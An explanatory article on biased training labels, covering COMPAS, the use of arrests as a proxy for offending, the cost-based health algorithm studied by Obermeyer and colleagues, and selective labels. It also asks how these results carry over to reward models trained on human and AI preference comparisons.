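# Biased training labels in risk prediction and in human feedback: do the known results apply to reward models?

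## What are labels, and how do risk predictors and reward models learn from them?

A label is the answer attached to an example in a dataset. A spam filter learns from old messages, each labeled as spam or not. A program that predicts serious illness learns from old patient files, each labeled with what later happened to the patient. Training adjusts each program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the program learns that error too.

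Biased training labels are a problem for both risk predictors and reward models. Risk predictors estimate how likely a person is to commit a crime, default on a loan or need medical care, and courts, banks and hospitals act on the estimates. Reward models score the answers of AI systems during training, and they learn to score from people who compare answers and pick the better one. Researchers know a good deal about such labels in risk prediction. Whether that knowledge applies to reward models depends on how each kind of system gets its labels and what a label stands for.

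### The target and the recorded label

The standard example comes from American criminal courts. After an arrest, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. According to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), more than 60% of the US population lives in places where risk assessment tools inform such decisions.

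The judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime after release. This is the target, Y*. Nobody can observe it reliably, because many crimes never reach the police. The court's data instead show whether police arrested the person again, which is the recorded label, Y. The facts the tool takes as input, such as age and the number of past arrests, are the features, X.

A risk score estimates E[Y|X], the average value of the recorded label among people with features X. For a yes-or-no label, this average is a probability. If police rearrest 30 of every 100 defendants with a certain age and record, the correct score for such a defendant is 0.30. But the judge wants to know E[Y*|X], the rate of new offences. More data would make the estimate of the rearrest rate more precise, but would not turn it into an estimate of the rate of new offences.

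Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of reoffending, and police never arrest an innocent person. Half of all offences lead to an arrest where the first defendant lives, but only a quarter do where the second lives. Their chances of rearrest are then 20% and 10%, so a model that predicts rearrest perfectly would rate the first defendant as twice the risk of the second. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) makes the general point that people with equal chances of reoffending may have unequal chances of rearrest.

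A systematic difference of this kind is usually called label bias, and it also occurs well outside the courts. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the example of hospitals that want to find the patients with the greatest medical need but have data on medical spending instead.

### Random error, group-dependent error and selective labels

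Recorded labels can be wrong in several ways, and the possible remedies depend on which one applies. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) sort them with a causal diagram in *Ground(less) Truth*. Besides X, Y and Y*, the diagram includes the decision D, such as release or detention, and facts Z that the human decision-maker sees but the model does not, such as what a caller tells a social worker on the phone. A "measurement model" connects the target Y* to the recorded label Y. Anyone who trains on arrests and reads the output as a risk of crime assumes the measurement model Y* = Y, usually without saying so. Testing the predictor on new cases cannot check this assumption, because those cases are also labeled with Y rather than Y*.

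Random error is the mildest fault. The recorded label equals the target plus noise unrelated to the person's features, like a bathroom scale that reads a little high on some days and a little low on others. With enough data, the noise averages out and a model can still recover the target without bias. Yes-or-no labels are slightly harder to handle because mistakes in one direction may be more common than mistakes in the other, which Guerdan and colleagues call class-dependent error. If police everywhere caught one offender in four and arrested no one else, every risk score would be a quarter of what it should be, but the scores would still rank people correctly.

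Group-dependent error is label error whose rate or direction differs between groups, such as the two neighbourhoods in the example of the two defendants. It spoils the ranking too. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who delivered drugs. It found that the geographic concentration of police led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. They also cite a study that used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much people sped, and found that police ticketing for speeding still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for actual speeding. The researchers could detect the error in both studies only because they had a second source of information about the target. The size of the error also depends on the offence. According to *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for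 Offense*, there is ample evidence of unequal arrest risk for drug and traffic offences, which police go out and look for, while some researchers have argued that arrests for violent crime are close to unbiased by race.

Selective labels are a different problem because some cases have no label. A court can see whether a defendant is rearrested only if a judge released that defendant. Child welfare agencies also learn about some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the families they chose to investigate. To learn about the missing cases from the recorded ones, an analyst needs overlap, meaning that every relevant kind of case has some chance of getting a label. For the courts, this requires P(D = release | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs. If judges never release defendants with a certain record, the data contain no information about how such people behave after release.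 Overlap is not enough if the judges relied on something in Z, such as a defendant's demeanour, that also predicts the outcome.

Guerdan and colleagues apply the same notation to human ratings. When people rate online comments for toxicity, the rating is Y and the toxicity that matters in actual use is Y*. They class such tasks as ones where the decision does not affect the outcome, and say that selective labels do not arise there. They also exclude systems that generate text from their framework. The framework therefore covers only part of the human feedback process, since people rate responses and a language model then learns to generate responses that would get better ratings.

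### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers turned to human feedback because nobody could write down a formula for a good answer. People can much more easily say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train models.

A language model that can already follow instructions receives a prompt, x, and produces two responses, y and y′. A person who judges responses for training, called a rater, reads both and chooses one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the rater often marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and some early work used eight points so that ties were impossible. Training then typically reduces the mark to a choice of A or B, which discards how strong the preference was. The chosen response may not be good, since a rater who sees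 two wrong responses picks the one that is less wrong.

Each comparison therefore leaves a short record consisting of the prompt, the two responses and the choice. A reward model learns from many thousands of such records to give any response a score, r(x,y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its input is the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%. The gap that gives a probability p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If 80% of raters prefer y, the odds are 4 to 1, so the gap is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.20.

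Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training procedure computes −ln σ(winner's score − loser's score), and it adjusts the scores to minimize the total. A comparison adds 0.22 to the total if the model scores the winner 1.39 higher than the loser, and 1.61 if it scores the loser 1.39 higher. The procedure can reduce that amount by raising the winner's score relative to the loser's.

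The formula assumes, among other things, that gaps add up, so if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C about 94% of the time (odds of 16 to 1). Real people's preferences may not fit this pattern. *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with Lambert's textbook notes that preferences depend on framing, change during labelling, and can be circular when the choices are complex. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the formula comes from the study of games between many players, while reward models have to work with very sparse comparisons. A chess player has a long record of games, but a response may appear in only one comparison, so the reward model has to score it by features it shares with other responses, much as a risk predictor scores a defendant by the records of similar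 defendants.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that raters' choices determine only the gaps between rewards. Adding 10 points to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The gap between two responses equals the log-odds that a rater chooses one over the other, which is the counterpart of E[Y|X] in the courts. The target is the real difference in quality between the two responses, but the recorded label is the rater's choice, and the reward model estimates that choice.

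A random flip occurs when a rater accidentally clicks the wrong button and records a comparison backwards, whatever the responses contain. If a rater tends to pick the longer response regardless of its merits, the error is a directional bias, and more comparisons from similar raters reinforce it. Lambert lists length among the known problems, along with formatting habits, the first words of a response, and sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of truth.

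In the last step, developers further train the language model, now called the policy. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, which limits how much it changes to increase its reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for this kind of training, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this final step, according to Lambert. Court risk scores have no comparable step, because no one trains defendants to get low scores.

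### Four meanings of "group"

In risk prediction, "group-dependent error" usually refers to the defendant's group. The defendant is the person the record describes, the person the error is about, and the person who may be jailed if the score is too high. In human feedback, different people fill these roles, and the term can refer to the group of any of them.

It can refer to the raters, who may be professionals working for a data company or ordinary users who click on one of two answers. If older and younger raters choose differently, the label depends on who produces it. In criminal justice, the closest counterpart to the raters is the police force that makes the arrests, not the person arrested.

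It can also refer to the users who write the prompts. Sometimes they are also the raters, which makes the two meanings hard to separate. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about specialised topics and also like highly technical answers. Training a reward model on such data makes it hard to learn whether technical detail suits the topic or the person asking. One remedy under discussion is to have one group write the prompts and another judge the responses, although this makes long conversations hard to collect.

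A response can also affect the people it is about. For example, a user might ask for a reference letter for a job applicant, and raters might accept weaker praise for some applicants than for others. Much like defendants, the applicants bear the consequences but have no part in the labelling.

Finally, the group can be a property of the text, such as its dialect or style. Raters may favour a response in standard English over one that says the same thing in a regional dialect. This case fits the Bradley-Terry formula most directly, because the feature differs between the two responses and so enters the reward gap. A feature of the prompt is the same for both responses, so if raters were more generous by the same amount towards every response to a certain group of users, the generosity would cancel out. This could not happen with arrest records. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn against relying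 on this cancellation, since the prompt usually changes which qualities count. For example, a summary should be shorter than a story.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Human raters were once the only source of reliable feedback for this kind of training, but by 2026 they are one of several. Developers often skip the rater when a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. Such checks provide an independent standard because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the response. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) credits training on checkable rewards with substantial gains in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, but notes that many "fuzzy" tasks have no easy, objective check. Developers can also combine checkable rewards with reward models. The Chinese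 reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was trained at large scale on checkable problems, and a final stage added reward models for general preferences.

For the fuzzy tasks, the main alternative to a human rater is another AI model. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI judgement at less than a cent. Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback has become the default, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The exact mixture of human and AI feedback used to train the newest models is not public.

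In *Human or Synthetic?* (November 2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues trained three small open models on human or AI-generated preference data of equal cost. At every budget up to $1,000, the AI-generated data did as well or better. Human data costing $13,000 beat the best result from AI-generated data for two of the three models on general helpfulness, but for none of them on summarisation. These results call for some caution because an AI judge did the scoring and might share the preferences of the AI that labelled the training data. To check the judge against human opinion, two members of the team rated just 50 comparisons per task. They agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and only 60% of the summaries, and the judge agreed with them at roughly similar rates.

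An AI judge's choice is an opinion about a response, so it is a recorded label just as a human rater's choice is. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias, which affects the data systematically. The same textbook describes human biases toward length, formatting and flattery, so "little bias" can only mean less bias than AI judges have.

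## How do recorded outcomes with group-dependent error distort a predictor?

The distortion in the example of the two defendants also affects whole groups. Suppose two groups reoffend at the same rate, 30%, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and 80% in the other. The recorded rearrest rate will then be 15% for the lightly policed group and 24% for the heavily policed group. A risk tool is calibrated to arrests if, for example, police go on to rearrest 20% of the people it scores at 20%. If the tool is calibrated this way within each group, its average score will be 1.6 times as high for the heavily policed group, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

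The same arithmetic applies to every defendant if police catch a constant share of the reoffenders within each group. The score is then the true risk multiplied by that share:

| True risk of reoffending | Score if lightly policed (50% caught) | Score if heavily policed (80% caught) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 16% |
| 30% | 15% | 24% |
| 40% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |

Each column is in the right order, so the tool can still rank people correctly within a group, but not across groups. A lightly policed defendant with a true risk of 40% scores 20%, while a heavily policed defendant with a true risk of 30% scores 24%. If a judge detains everyone who scores above 20%, that cutoff corresponds to a true risk of 40% for lightly policed defendants and 25% for heavily policed ones.

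Hiding the group from the tool would help only if no other feature revealed it. With two groups of equal size and no such feature, everyone with a true risk of 30% would score 19.5%, halfway between 15% and 24%. But risk tools commonly use the number of past arrests, which depends on how heavily police patrol an area. Even the ranking within a group becomes unreliable if the detection rate varies within the group, for instance if police catch young offenders more often than older ones.

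### How much hidden crime would change the findings on COMPAS?

In practice, nobody knows the detection rates. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, therefore calculated how conclusions about a risk tool would change under different assumptions about undetected crime. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. It starts from a general version of the multiplication in the table:

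E[Y|x,a] = (1 − γ(x,a)) E[Y*|x,a]

Here a is the defendant's group, and γ(x,a) is the share of reoffenders with features x in group a whom police fail to rearrest. In the example above, γ is 0.5 for the lightly policed group and 0.2 for the heavily policed group. The formula assumes that police miss some offenders but never arrest an innocent person. To keep the algebra short, the main analysis also assumes that police catch every Black defendant who reoffends. The paper calls both assumptions implausible and shows in a supplement how to drop the second.

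Their main case is COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, meaning that among defendants who were not rearrested, it had rated a larger share of the Black defendants as high-risk. The false negative rate, the share of rearrested defendants rated low-risk, was higher for white defendants. Critics replied that COMPAS was calibrated for both races. Several researchers then proved that a tool cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates when the groups have different rearrest rates. One popular interpretation of these proofs is that the unequal error rates were only a by-product of unequal rearrest rates.

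Fogliato and colleagues tested this reading by supposing that white and Black defendants really reoffend equally often. For that to be true, 12% of all white defendants must be hidden reoffenders, meaning people who reoffended without a rearrest. Call this share α. The records show a false positive rate of 0.23 and a false negative rate of 0.48 for white defendants. The true rates depend on how COMPAS had scored the hidden reoffenders, which nobody can look up, but α limits how far the true rates can be from the recorded ones. Let p₀₁ be the share of white defendants whom police did not rearrest (0) and whom COMPAS rated as high-risk (1), and define p₀₀, p₁₀ and p₁₁ in the same way. The limits are:

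(p₀₁ − α)/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ p₀₁/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

p₁₀/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (p₁₀ + α)/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

Suppose that police rearrest 40 of every 100 white defendants. Given the recorded error rates, COMPAS rated about 19 of these 40 as low-risk and about 14 of the other 60 as high-risk. Now suppose that 12 of the 60 did reoffend but were not rearrested, so that 52 people reoffended and 48 did not. If COMPAS had rated all 12 as high-risk, its false positive rate would be 2 of 48 (4%) and its false negative rate would be 19 of 52 (37%). If it had rated all 12 as low-risk, the false positive rate would be 14 of 48 (29%) and the false negative rate would be 31 of 52 (60%).

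Even if Black and white defendants had reoffended at equal rates, COMPAS's error rates would still have differed by race. Counting the hidden reoffenders would raise the white false positive rate towards the Black one only if COMPAS had rated fewer than 23% of them as high-risk, and would lower the white false negative rate towards the Black one only if it had rated more than 52% of them as high-risk. Both conditions cannot hold, so at least one of the two racial gaps would be wider than the records show. If the share were between 23% and 52%, both would be wider.

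The 12% figure is an assumption. It is more plausible for drug offences than for violent crime, for which Fogliato and colleagues note that the limited evidence does not point to unequal enforcement as a major factor. In surveys, white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often. Most arrests in existing data are for lower-level offences, so the problem is likely to be worse for a tool trained on all arrests than for one trained on violent crime alone. The analysis also assumes that every defendant has a recorded outcome and that past arrests do not influence where police patrol next.

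Smaller amounts of hidden reoffending could invalidate the main defence of COMPAS, which is that its scores are calibrated. If 7% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS could fail a standard test of calibration however those people were spread over the scores. With 4%, it could fail for some distributions. On another version of the test, 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough for it to fail if COMPAS had given them all a score of 8 out of 10. Hidden reoffending can also make a tool look worse calibrated than it is. A tool that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but it could be well calibrated to actual reoffending if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped rearrest.

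The quality of the ranking is also uncertain. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a tool scores a random reoffender higher than a random person who did not reoffend. COMPAS has a recorded AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants. With α at 12%, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.84. These extremes would occur only if the hidden reoffenders all had the lowest scores or all had the highest scores among the people without a rearrest, which the authors consider unlikely.

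Arrest records could reveal the detection rate if police caught a constant share of reoffenders within each group and some people in each group were certain to reoffend. The highest rearrest rate in a group would then equal its detection rate. Fogliato and colleagues applied this technique to the COMPAS data and estimated that police miss 12% to 18% of white reoffenders, depending on the prediction method. A second technique, which assumes that the features perfectly determine who reoffends, gave 54% or 55%. Both techniques generally gave lower figures for Black reoffenders, but the researchers attributed that difference to weak predictions and to assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice. The estimates are therefore not a sound basis for correcting the scores.

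COMPAS is not unusual. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of analysis to other sorts of bias and judged that 69% of the realistic datasets among those commonly used to test fairness methods have a questionable stand-in for the target. Of the fairness measures they examined, the most fragile was predictive parity, which requires that flagged people in each group have the outcome equally often. The most robust was demographic parity, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. It doesn't use outcomes, so errors in them cannot affect it. This is only a limited reason to favor demographic parity, since a tool could satisfy it by flagging people at random.

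### Medical costs in place of medical need

Undetected crime leaves no record, so the COMPAS analysis had to rely on assumptions. Hospital data can contain both the recorded label and a good measure of the target. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had both for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million people a year. The algorithm in the study used a patient's past insurance claims to predict future medical costs. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor, who could recommend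 enrolment.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the white patients' 3.8, so the same score did not mean the same average need. Diagnoses depend on access to doctors, which makes a count of chronic conditions an imperfect measure of need, but laboratory tests and vital signs also showed more uncontrolled illness among Black patients at a given score.

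The cause was a gap in spending. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients at the same level of health, according to KevinMD's *The unintended consequences of population health algorithms* (2020), a commentary on the study. Average costs hide this gap. Black patients cost more on average ($8,442 a year, against $7,540 for white patients) because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. Finding the gap requires a measure of sickness, so that equally sick patients can be compared.

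To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. According to a summary by NIHCM, a US health care research foundation, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm was designed to predict costs, and it did so about equally accurately for both races, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) notes. The cost data were also correct. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), the label would have passed an ordinary check of whether it was reliable and well measured. The mistake was using cost as a measure of need. When Obermeyer's team and the algorithm's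 developer tested a version that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions along with costs, the racial gap shrank by more than 80%.

### When does an extra feature make predictions worse?

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that giving a model every available feature can make its predictions worse when the label is biased. The usual advice is to include every feature, on the grounds that the model can ignore the useless ones, and that advice is sound if the label differs from the target only by random error.

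Compare a simple model, which predicts the recorded label Y from features X, with a complex model that also uses another feature, Z. Write Ŷ for the complex model's prediction. On the target Y*, the mean squared error of the complex model minus that of the simple model is:

E[Var(Y|X)] − E[Var(Y|X,Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ,Y*|X)]

The difference between the first two terms is the amount by which Z improves predictions of the recorded label, and it is never negative. The last term depends on whether, among people with the same X, the complex model gives higher predictions to those with a higher value of the target. If it gives them lower predictions, or if its predictions are unrelated to the target among people with the same X, the whole expression is positive and the complex model is worse.

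When the prediction is linear in Z, this means the predictor should omit Z if, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with the recorded label but negatively correlated with the target, or the reverse. Even when the two signs match, the formula implies that in the linear case Z makes predictions of the target worse if its effect on the recorded label is more than twice as large as its effect on the target.

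A neighbourhood can easily meet the condition. Suppose two people each have two past arrests. Where police catch 80% of offences, two arrests correspond to about 2.5 offences, and where police catch half, they correspond to about four. If each person's future offending falls halfway between their past level and an average of one offence in both neighbourhoods, the person in the heavily policed area can expect to commit 1.75 offences and the person in the lightly policed area 2.5. Multiplying by the detection rates gives 1.4 future arrests in the heavily policed area and 1.25 in the lightly policed one. A model trained on arrests would correctly learn that heavy policing predicts more arrests, but anyone who read its scores as a risk of crime would wrongly conclude that the person in the heavily policed area is more dangerous.

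Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation in which behaviour and policing both affect arrests. When the neighbourhood had little influence on behaviour, leaving it out of the model made predictions of arrests worse and predictions of behaviour better.

They also used real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. The records included rearrests but not undetected offences, so they had to simulate the offending. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. The simpler model predicted offending better under the assumption that, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed districts reoffended less, while the model with location did better if they were assumed to reoffend sufficiently more. The records contain no evidence about which assumption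 is right, so whether to use location depends on what an analyst believes about crime and policing.

The health data allow a more direct test. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict medical costs, using a public, synthetic version of the Obermeyer data. The complex model had 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, while the simple model had only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. However many places the programme had, the simple model found more of these high-need patients, and it also selected more Black patients. Both models learned from the same biased label, so part of the harm came from features that helped to predict spending but added little about need.

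Leaving out a feature also discards what it shows about errors in the label. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) keeps the neighbourhood in the simulated arrest example and models how behaviour and policing lead to arrests. Its predictions were better than those of the model without the neighbourhood. But it needed good prior estimates of how strongly the neighbourhood affects behaviour and how strongly behaviour affects arrests, because arrest data alone do not determine either. Dropping the feature requires knowing only the direction of its relationship with the target.

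### Fairness constraints on biased labels

A common response to unequal error rates is to add a fairness constraint to the training. The constraint might require every group to have the same false positive rate, or the same true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the model flags). Developers can calculate these rates only from the recorded labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) shows that when the error in those labels differs by group, such a constraint can make a model both less accurate and less fair.

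The two groups from the beginning of the section show how this can happen. Suppose a model flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, so it is equally accurate about their real behaviour. Of every 100 people in the lightly policed group, 85 have no rearrest, but 15 of those 85 did reoffend. The model flags 70% of these 15 and 20% of the other 70, which gives a recorded false positive rate of 29%. In the heavily policed group, 76 people have no rearrest and only 6 of them reoffended, so the recorded rate is 24%. The model therefore appears unfair to the lightly policed group. To satisfy a constraint that false positive rates be equal, the developer would have to make the model treat the two groups differently, although it had treated them equally.

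Wang and colleagues prove a more extreme result for two groups that are identical except for their labels. One group has correct labels, and in the other a fixed share of the labels is flipped in both directions. Some recorded positives in the mislabeled group are therefore actual negatives. A good model will not flag them, so its recorded true positive rate looks too low for that group. Only a model that flags actual positives and actual negatives at the same rate satisfies the constraint exactly, and such a model is useless.

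In an experiment on Adult, a standard dataset for testing fairness methods, researchers flipped 30% of the women's labels and left the men's labels alone. They then trained one model without a constraint and another that had to have equal true positive rates for men and women. The constraint reduced accuracy more for men, whose labels were correct (from 80.4% to 73.0%), than for women (from 91.6% to 88.3%). It also raised the false positive rate from 47% to 84% for men and from 53% to 78% for women.

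A fairness constraint can also make a model look fair when it isn't. In a small worked example, Wang and colleagues gave one group correct labels and made a quarter of the other group's labels wrong. Measured against the recorded labels, the constrained model's true positive rate was 50% in both groups, but measured against the correct labels, it was 67% in the mislabeled group and still 50% in the other. Separate models for the two groups would have classified everyone correctly.

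Wang and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the hidden unfairness. If a model has equal recorded error rates in both groups, they calculate the true gap as:

gap in true positive rates = |recorded true positive rate − recorded false positive rate| × difference in the share of positives that the labels miss

For a model with recorded true and false positive rates of 80% and 20%, and labels that miss 50% of the positives in one group and 20% in the other, the gap in the true positive rate would be 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percentage points. This figure is doubtful because its derivation assumes that the model's output carries no information about the target beyond what the recorded label gives. The stated reason is that the model learned only from recorded labels. But the model also uses the features, which are usually related to the target. If police catch a random half of the reoffenders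 and arrest nobody else, the people they catch are a representative sample of all reoffenders, so the true positive rate is the same whether it is measured on arrests or on offences, and there is no 18-point gap. The theorem about identical groups and the worked example do not depend on the doubtful assumption.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which constraints improved accuracy because the labels were equally unreliable in every group. When the error rates differ but are known, a developer can adjust both the training loss and the constraint to allow for them. The researchers tested this method using errors they had added themselves, since they had no real dataset with known error rates.

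## What goes wrong when outcomes are recorded only for some people?

Undetected crime gives some people the wrong label, whereas detention before trial leaves the label missing. A judge deciding bail wants to know whether the defendant would return for trial if released. Jailed defendants almost always appear in court because the jail brings them there, so their attendance doesn't show whether they would have returned on their own.

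Suppose 1,000 defendants look alike on paper, with the same age, charge and criminal record. If released, 500 of them would each have a 10% chance of failing to appear in court, and the other 500 would each have a 50% chance. The judge can tell the two groups apart by talking to the defendants, and releases all 500 of the first group but only 100 of the second.

| | Defendants | Would fail if released | Released | Recorded failures |
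|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Higher risk | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 600 | 100 (16.7%) |

A model trained on the 600 released defendants learns a failure rate of 16.7%. That rate is correct for people this judge would release, but the rate for all 1,000 defendants is 30%. In symbols, the model estimates P(Y=1|X, D=release) instead of P(Y=1|X). A court that used this estimate to justify releasing all 1,000 would expect 167 failures and get 300.

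### What reweighting can and cannot repair

If the file did record the difference between the two kinds of defendant, the analyst could correct the estimate. The usual method is inverse probability weighting, which counts each released defendant 1/P(D=release|X) times. The judge released every lower-risk defendant, so each counts once. The judge released only one in five higher-risk defendants, so each one released counts five times and also represents four others in jail. The weighted number of failures is 50 × 1 + 50 × 5 = 300 out of 1,000, which matches the true rate.

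Without that information in the file, all 1,000 defendants seem to have had the same 60% chance of release. Every released defendant then gets the same weight, 1.67, and the estimate stays at 16.7%. Reweighting works only if release is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features. The records cannot confirm this, because they lack outcomes for the people in jail. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting patients' neurological recovery, calls such assumptions difficult to justify when the missing labels depend on the same judgements that the model is meant to support.

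When the judge saw more than the file contains, the data still limit the true failure rate to a range. The rate is 10% if all 400 detained defendants would have appeared, and 50% if none would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only a range for this case. It obtains a single answer only when the recorded features account for the selection and overlap holds.

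Knowing the overall rate of an outcome can narrow the range of possible rates among people whose outcomes weren't recorded. In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) studied breast cancer in 54,746 younger British women, of whom 51% had a mammogram within ten years. About 3% of the tested women were diagnosed with cancer. The rate among untested women could be quite different, because doctors and patients may act on symptoms that the data omit. But public health statistics put the overall rate at about 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested. Similarly, if the court in the bail example somehow knew that the overall rate was 30%, it could work out that half of the detained defendants would have failed to appear, but not which ones. To estimate individual risks, Balachandar and colleagues also had to assume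 that the influence of unrecorded facts takes a particular form and that some features affect testing only through a patient's risk.

### Comparing an algorithm with judges

Courts considering a risk tool want to know whether it would make better decisions than their judges. This is hard to test because the tool might recommend releasing defendants whom judges detained, and nobody observed what those defendants would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

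Suppose the judge in the example, who releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, is the stricter of two. Of those 600, 100 fail to appear. The more lenient judge receives another 1,000 defendants of the same kind and releases 800, made up of all 500 lower-risk defendants and 300 of the others. Of these 800, 200 fail to appear (50 lower-risk defendants and 150 others). To test an algorithm at the strict judge's release rate, the analyst takes the lenient judge's 800 released defendants and removes the 200 to whom the algorithm gives the highest risk scores. The analyst can then count from the records how many of the remaining 600 failed to appear and compare that number with the strict judge's 100, without guessing what any detained defendant would have done.

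An algorithm given only the identical files would remove 200 people at random, and about 150 failures would remain. Contraction would therefore correctly show that the strict judge does better, even though the file does not contain the facts the judge used. If real files differed in ways that judges neglected, an algorithm might remove 200 people of whom 120 had failed to appear. Only 80 failures would then remain, and the algorithm would do better than the strict judge.

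The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases at random, so that both judges receive similar defendants. It also requires a judge more lenient than the one being compared, and it cannot test release rates above the most lenient judge's. If that judge handled few cases, the result will be imprecise. The method also counts the 200 people the lenient judge detained as detained by the algorithm. The algorithm alone might have released some of them, so strictly speaking the test applies to the algorithm as a second filter after a lenient judge.

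Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) calls contraction a heuristic and says the work on bail showed that algorithms can do better than some judges at reducing reoffending. Judges do not always benefit from seeing more than the file contains. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions and concluded that judges appear to respond to noise as if it were signal.

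Random assignment also helps to estimate the effects of policies that no judge has followed. The lenient judge's caseload is representative and contains 200 known failures and 200 detained people, so if the court released everyone, between 20% and 40% would fail to appear. This range is narrower than the 10% to 50% from the strict judge's records. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, calculated similar ranges for bail judges in New York City. They found that the additional people released under such a policy would have higher rates of misconduct than the people judges already release.

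Many earlier studies assumed that judges agree on who is riskier and differ only in how much risk they accept. Statistical tests frequently reject this assumption, and Kolesár and colleagues did not need it to evaluate a policy of releasing everyone. They learned much less about a quota that would make the stricter 90% of judges match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. The stricter judges might fill the quota with defendants whom no judge has ever released, and the data don't show how such people behave after release. The researchers obtained useful ranges only after they assumed a limit on how often judges disagree, based on panels in which several judges had ruled on the same cases.

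### Cases that all experts decide the same way

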